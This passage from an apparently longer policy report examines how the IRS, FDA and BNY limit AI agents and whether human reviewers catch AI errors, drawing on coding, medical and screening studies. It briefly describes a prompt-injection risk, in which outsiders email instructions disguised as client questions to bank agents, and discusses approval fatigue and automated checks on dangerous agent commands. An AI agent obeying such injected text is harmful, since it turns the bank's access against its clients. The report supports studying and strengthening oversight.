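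The Treasury Department's 2025 inventory lists two other agentic tools at the IRS, neither deployed at the time, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. One would route scanned mail from taxpayers. It could choose a destination for each document as it arrives or write routing rules for other software to apply. The second design is easier to oversee because an employee can read and correct the rules before any mail moves.

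The other tool, the IaaP Accelerator, checks for security and compliance failures in the code that configures the agency's cloud systems. Treasury classed it as high-impact. Its inventory entry refers to "bounded decisions" with "human-in-the-loop accountability", so the tool may make some decisions itself. But "accountability" could mean that an engineer approves each decision or only that an engineer answers for it afterwards.

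Agentforce is not one of the two agentic tools, although Axios had already reported its rollout. Treasury may have given it a different label, or may have left it out because OMB lets agencies certify that they use commercial off-the-shelf AI instead of listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. More worryingly, GAO found that the IRS inventory omitted several AI tools that the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases. The inventories are therefore a poor guide to how many agents an agency has.

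The IRS's governance of AI is also incomplete. Its policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses, but the Treasury's tax inspector general found inconsistencies in how the agency tracks data-quality checks on high-impact models (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency has hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. GAO adds that after cutting staff, the IRS had not identified the skills it needs to support AI. An agency with these gaps has a practical reason to keep AI agents from making final decisions, whatever the law requires, because it would struggle to show that they decide well.

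### Research and drafting at the FDA

The FDA regulates agents in medical devices and also uses them in its own work. In December 2025 it made agentic tools available to all employees. FDA (2025) suggested using them for reviews of new products, inspections, safety monitoring after a product goes on sale, and managing meetings. Staff can choose whether to use them. A spokesperson called the technology "exploratory" and said the agents do not make regulatory decisions, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*.

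The FDA has expanded the data access of Elsa, its internal AI tool, since launching it in June 2025. At first, employees had to upload their documents to it. By May 2026, the FDA had released Elsa 4.0, which lets staff create custom agents. It had also merged more than 40 data sources into one platform, HALO, and begun connecting Elsa to it so that staff could query the data without uploading files. Elsa can search the web through a controlled feature but has no direct internet connection. The FDA says that its experts verify the inputs, the analysis and how staff use the output.

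Officials described some of the FDA's technical controls at a conference that spring. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026) lists access controls that separate the agency's centres, such as those for drugs and biological products. The FDA connects models to its data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, which keeps an audit trail of what the AI retrieved. An automated test, REN Bench, compares the models' outputs with the FDA's own datasets. These controls accompanied the wider access, but it is unclear whether a model had to reach a particular score on REN Bench before the FDA connected it to more data.

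By law, the FDA may not use one company's application to inform its review of another's, which restricts what these agents may do with the data. An agent with access to both applications might compare a new drug's manufacturing process with a rival's secret one, and the reviewer might never know where the resulting idea came from. Turow points out that clumsy older systems kept some data apart by accident, a protection that a merged platform can remove. The agent's access has to depend on the particular application under review, because separating data by FDA centre could still leave two rival companies' applications together at the drug centre.

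Reliability is another reason for the limits. Steven Musser, a senior FDA food scientist, warned that an AI tool may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without weighing the quality of the studies. A scientist who sees only the count could reach the wrong conclusion if the three papers describe the better experiments. The tool's answers can also vary from one query to the next.

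AI already affects how closely the FDA inspects a business, although Musser described an inspection driven entirely by AI as theoretical. A pilot announced in May 2026 uses AI to identify low-risk facilities for a one-day inspection. If a facility is wrongly classified as low-risk, the mistake could be hard to notice, because the company has no reason to complain about a short inspection.

The reported results are limited. More than 70% of staff were using Elsa by December 2025, according to the FDA's own data, but that measures adoption, not the quality of the work. Officials also reported 98% accuracy when AI helps to redact confidential information from documents the FDA releases to the public. If that figure is per passage, 200 of every 10,000 passages would be wrong. Some of those mistakes would only hide harmless text, but others could reveal trade secrets, which the FDA can't take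 back after publication.

There are some doubts about how completely staff check the output. FDA officials had said publicly that the agency does not use AI for enforcement or external communications, but at the conference they acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about promotional materials. RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* quotes an outside expert who had seen feedback to companies that "does not make sense" and suspected that the reviewer might not have written it. This is one person's impression, and human reviewers also write confusing letters, but it shows why a company might want to know which parts of a letter came from an agent.

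How fast the FDA will go further is uncertain after turnover among its leaders, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

### BNY's digital employees

BNY, a New York bank that handles about $2.5 trillion in transactions a day, calls its agents "digital employees". Each can combine several agents and has its own login, so it can use the same applications as staff.

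BNY had two types of AI agent in mid-2025, one that repaired vulnerabilities in software code and one that validated payment instructions. The bank ran up to a few dozen copies of each and assigned every copy to a particular team so that none had broad access to the company's information, according to eDiscovery Today's *Digital Employees* (2025), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. The coding agent could write a repair and install it, but a human manager had to approve it first, according to Fast Company's *A look at how this bank is leading the AI workforce revolution* (2025).

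The most detailed account of the payments work is *The making of a frontier firm*, a promotional feature from Microsoft, one of BNY's suppliers. Thousands of payments a day used to need manual repair, often because an address was malformed or lacked a country code. The agent reads the address and calls a mapping service to find out, for example, whether "York" is in Britain, South Africa or Australia. It then checks the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review.

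Another digital employee handles clients' questions about payments. If a fund manager in Hong Kong emails at 2 a.m. New York time to ask why a transfer hasn't settled, the agent works alone to judge how urgent the message is, collect records from several systems and draft a reply. It does not send the reply, which waits in a queue for a human manager.

Microsoft reports that payment checks now take less than 30 seconds, down from five or six minutes, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. It gives no error rate for the agent or its reviewers. If the 30 seconds include the human review, the reviewer may have time to confirm a country code but would not have time to check the records behind a reply to a client.

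At BNY, a supervisor assigns each digital employee's work and can track its volume, missed transactions and approval outcomes on a live dashboard. Microsoft's feature article does not mention an emergency stop. BNY could presumably disable a digital employee's login, as it would a person's, but that would not recall a payment the bank had already released.

BNY has also widened its agents' permissions. In July 2025 it was planning to give them email so they could ask a manager for help with problems they couldn't resolve. By October it had more than 100 agents, and they had email accounts, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). The number of agents later grew to nearly 140.

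BNY built a shared AI platform and trained its staff before it automated their work, according to Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*. Microsoft describes a 16-step path from an idea to a working agent, with review boards, compliance checks and model-risk evaluations. Neither account specifies the accuracy an agent must reach to pass, or whether BNY required a separate review before adding email.

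Email adds a risk because it can let an outsider send text straight to the agent, including instructions disguised as a client's question. A manager who reviews the reply could catch a bad answer but might not notice which records the agent opened while writing it. BNY confines each agent to one team, which would limit the damage.

### Software that acts before a person does

A possible counter-example is "Forescout: AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement", which GovExec (2026) lists among the high-impact uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system. The name suggests that the software detects devices behaving oddly on the network and restricts them without waiting for approval. M-25-21 would allow that, since it recognises that some safety mechanisms have to act immediately. But the name doesn't establish what the software may block,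 whether staff confirm its choices, or whether it counts as an agent.

If it does act alone, stopping it quickly matters as much as stopping an intruder, because disconnecting the wrong hospital device could harm a patient. VA's chief AI officer can suspend or end any AI use that fails the minimum safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (2025). That authority helps when a tool repeatedly goes wrong, but the hospital also needs someone on duty at all hours who can reconnect a device.

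Health care also has clearer cases of software with the authority to finish a task. The firms in Medicare's WISeR pilot may let software approve treatment requests. Utah's prescription pilot requires physicians to review its agent's output for 250 patients before the agent gets more authority. At the IRS, Clifford said only that the agency would extend its fraud agent to other areas once it was "tested and proven to be successful".

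STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026), an opinion article, criticises the move from having people approve each output to having them monitor an agent and take over difficult cases. It compares the person monitoring to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. The comparison fits an agent that decides which cases to refer, but it fits BNY's payment agent less well because that agent submits its corrected payments for a person to review.

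### Why the limits exist

The table compares the main limits with the reasons that officials, suppliers or reporters gave for them.

| Limit | Reason given | Does a rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS fraud agent leaves the decision to an employee | Judgments belong to people | Not M-25-21 |
| IRS Agentforce agents can't pay out money | Guardrails built into the agents | Unclear |
| FDA agents make no regulatory decisions | The tools are exploratory | Unclear |
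| FDA staff and their agents must not use one company's application to review another's | Protection of trade secrets | Yes |
| Each BNY agent works within one team | Security | No specific rule for agents |
| BNY's payment corrections wait for a person | Trust, auditability and the cost of a mistake | No US bank guidance requires approval of every correction |

BNY's case has the most explicit explanation for limiting an agent's task. According to Microsoft, the bank kept its payment agent's task narrow because that made the agent trustworthy and auditable, "not because the technology couldn't do more". A misrouted payment could freeze a billion-dollar transfer. Reliability may also have been a reason, since an agent that is right 99 times in 100 may be capable of the work and still make too many mistakes for a bank of that size.

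Bank supervision may have contributed indirectly. SR 11-7 was still in force when BNY designed its first digital employees, and it favoured systems with one purpose and a checkable output. The payment agent fits that description well, and BNY's approval path includes model-risk evaluations. But fear of losing money might have led a bank to build the same agent even without SR 11-7. If BNY let its agents release payments without review now that the federal guidance excludes them, that would suggest the old guidance had held it back.

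Liability is even harder to isolate as a motive, because a single bad payment could bring a financial loss, a client's lawsuit and an examiner's criticism, and fear of any one of these gives a bank reason to add the same human check. Security is easier to identify because it leads to different controls, such as confining an agent to one team. In July 2025 JPMorgan Chase was still working out the right access and management controls for such agents, according to eDiscovery Today.

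Promising that people will decide can also help public agencies reassure staff and taxpayers. The FDA's Tiffany Branch acknowledged that staff are sceptical of AI and worry about their jobs, and taxpayers may not want software to judge them. A promise made to reassure people is easier to drop than a legal duty. The IRS workforce shrank from about 100,000 to 75,000 in 2025, and an Agriculture Department official had already called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of similar cuts. If the IRS runs short of people to read its agent's cases, M-25-21 would let it hand over some decisions too, if it met the seven practices and no other law reserved those decisions for an employee.

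## Whether human reviewers catch the errors of AI systems

The IRS, the FDA and BNY all leave the last step of an agent's work to an employee, and some of the rules covered so far require this. The arrangement protects people only if the employee notices the agent's errors. In two 2026 experiments with coding agents, reviewers missed most of the errors that no test or warning had flagged.

Reviewers do better when they have more time and learn about their own mistakes. The best evidence for combining people with AI comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan.

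### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that an official keeps discretion over the decision, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

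Green argues that all three approaches lack evidence that people can do the job. An organisation can avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token signature, although the SCHUFA judgment has since made this harder. Discretion often makes decisions worse. In several US jurisdictions, judges regularly overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants and so detained more people. Rules on "meaningful" input often call for explanations of the algorithm's output, but explanations can lead people to trust a wrong answer more.

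Green's second argument is that oversight rules legitimise flawed tools. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. Green finds this circular. There is no reason to use the score if it can't change any sentence, and if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy still apply.

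Human oversight can also shift the blame for an AI system's errors to the people who review its output. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green wants agencies to assume that human oversight doesn't work until they have shown that it does. Before adopting an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, with experiments showing that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide without the algorithm.

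Much of his evidence concerns risk scores that predate today's agents. Weak review can also be better than none, since a caseworker who catches 40% of wrongful refusals helps those claimants. But weak review is better only if the caseworker doesn't change too many correct decisions to wrong ones, and if the agency doesn't buy a worse tool because it expects the caseworker to catch the errors.

### Errors that nothing points out

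In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to write six functions with a coding agent. The agent got two right. In two others it made an error that the supplied tests exposed. In the remaining two it made a silent error, which passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

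Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a manager can't find the weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have been spent fixing it.

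Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

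Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and approved its commands one by one. Partway through, the researchers replaced one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

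Anthropic sells the agent and used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were working in a test environment, and people guarding their own database might be more careful. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests wear people down. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the automated check still misses 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

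In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the requests are probably harmless, and some of the rejections must be matters of taste. Still, the contrast suggests that people think harder about a single plan than about each command in a long series.

### Advice that looks well supported

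Reviewers also have to resist bad advice when they already know the right answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology were given 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites its sources, and could revise their own.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and CORA wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the citations seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where at least one did.

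The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may simply have been harder. Still, a vendor that adds sources to help reviewers check an agent's work should test whether the sources also make the agent's mistakes more persuasive.

How much AI advice helps depends on how good the AI is compared with the person. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which experts judged whether tissue samples were above or below a 25% threshold for tumour cells. The experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correctly in 29 and wrongly in 38. Time pressure didn't make the wrong switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

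In both experiments, the doctors formed a view before they saw the AI's advice. Green considers that technique promising, and it may well help, but it didn't stop them from abandoning correct answers. Explanations don't fully solve the problem either. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with a visual explanation.

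Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for human overseers to be aware of automation bias, but this awareness may do little to reduce it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after people received training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

None of these experiments tested caseworkers approving an AI agent's decisions about benefits. The nearest evidence is a randomised trial mentioned in *Due Process on Hold* (2026), in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

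### How people supervise agents in practice

People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of the company's coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for newer users.

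Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of errors caught. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

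The agent sometimes stops to ask for clarification, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but not when an error goes undetected by the agent.

Anthropic examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Some form of human involvement was visible for 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. About 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

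A practical compromise may be to require human approval only for consequential actions, which at that last rate would be about 8,000 in a sample of a million. But a Claude model classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering. An agent that issues benefit decisions would take consequential actions much more often.

### Sharing the work by risk

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard or AI-supported breast-cancer screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

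The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software hid these marks at first. The radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their own reading, although they could see the risk score from the start.

The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. That is about 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

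Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

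The trial is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment because radiologists were screening real patients and the researchers followed up the results. It supports the specific arrangement it tested, in which at least one experienced radiologist still read every scan. The trial can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks.

In a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, AI cleared about 70% of scans with no radiologist involved, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose by 15.2%, according to an abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer. However, 14.8% more women were called back for further tests.

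How work is divided between radiologists and AI matters as much as the AI's accuracy. Roy, Sossavi and Molière's review of different arrangements, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found that sorting scans by risk consistently halves radiologists' workload without reducing detection. Replacing the second radiologist with AI may only move the work to the meetings where radiologists settle disagreements.

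A welfare office can copy the method, but its results would be harder to check, because a missed cancer is usually discovered eventually, while a wrongful refusal may never be discovered if the claimant doesn't appeal.

### The arithmetic of review

If an agency's AI agent made 10,000 benefit decisions a day and employees spent three minutes checking each one, the checks would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 eight-hour shifts without breaks. Few agencies could spare that many people, and an Agriculture Department official has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable".

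Three minutes is far longer than the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a denial, but it is still short for a benefits case. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a US state where experienced caseworkers reviewing food benefits took just under five minutes to check only a household's income and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check.

The agency could instead check only the riskiest fifth of its decisions. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

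- The agent gets 4% of decisions wrong, or 400 a day.
- A three-minute check catches 40% of the errors, close to the rate in the coding experiment, and a 7.5-minute check catches 60%.
- The riskiest fifth contains 70% of the errors.
- Reviewers wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions they check.

| Arrangement | Hours a day | Shifts needed | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
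| Check all 10,000 for 3 minutes | 500 | 63 | 160 | 96 |
| Check the riskiest 2,000 for 3 minutes | 100 | 13 | 112 | 17 |
| Check the riskiest 2,000 for 7.5 minutes | 250 | 32 | 168 | 17 |

Under these assumptions, checking fewer cases more slowly catches slightly more errors than checking everything, and takes half the time. Reviewers also change far fewer correct decisions to wrong ones, because they see fewer correct decisions. After subtracting the errors reviewers introduce, checking everything prevents 64 errors a day and the slower check prevents 151.

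The result depends heavily on how well the risk score picks out errors. If the score were no better than chance, the selected fifth would contain only 80 errors, and the slower check would catch 48 of them. Even with the better score, 120 errors a day remain among the 8,000 decisions that nobody checks, so the agency should also check a random sample of those. A sample of 200 would contain about three errors a day, enough to show within a few weeks whether the score is missing a whole type of case.

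Software can also show reviewers where to look. Chohlas-Wood used real records of food-benefit errors to simulate a system that flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the typical state, bringing payment errors below the federal threshold cost about seven times as much with risk scores alone as with scores and flags combined.

That is a simulation, which assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags but only 50% of those they have to find themselves. Software also cannot flag income that a claimant never reported. The idea is still attractive because a flag gives the reviewer a reason to doubt a decision, unlike CORA's citations, which gave physicians a reason to accept one.

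### Approval, intervention and governance

The evidence least supports requiring prior approval for large numbers of routine actions. Each request takes time and may make reviewers less likely to give the next one proper attention. Prior approval makes more sense for actions that are rare, serious and hard to undo, provided the reviewer has time to examine each one.

Most of the experiments tested people checking a machine's answer. A rule that a person must make the decision, such as California's rule on clinicians and denials of care, requires more than checking. The task is closer to the Swedish radiologists' first reading, which they did before turning on the AI's marks. This kind of rule is also the most expensive, because the agent saves little of the time needed to reach a decision.

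Intervention requirements depend on a signal that something is wrong, such as the failed tests that led participants in the coding experiment to the visible errors. A buyer that relies on intervention should therefore invest in alarms and checks of randomly chosen cases. Experienced users of coding agents seem to prefer supervising by intervention, but Anthropic's figures don't show how many serious errors they catch.

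Green's proposal is essentially a strict governance requirement, although that kind of rule requires the least of a reviewer in any single case. Under the proposal, the agency would have to test its reviewers as well as the software. M-25-21's seven practices include testing the AI and training its operators, but not measuring how many errors those operators catch.

An agency can measure fairly cheaply how often its reviewers catch errors. Over a month, it could plant 100 known errors in the ordinary queue, make sure none of them reached a claimant, and count how many the reviewers caught. If they caught 40, the true catch rate would probably be between 30% and 50%. The agency could then decide whether to give reviewers more time, send them fewer cases, or stop using the AI agent for these decisions.
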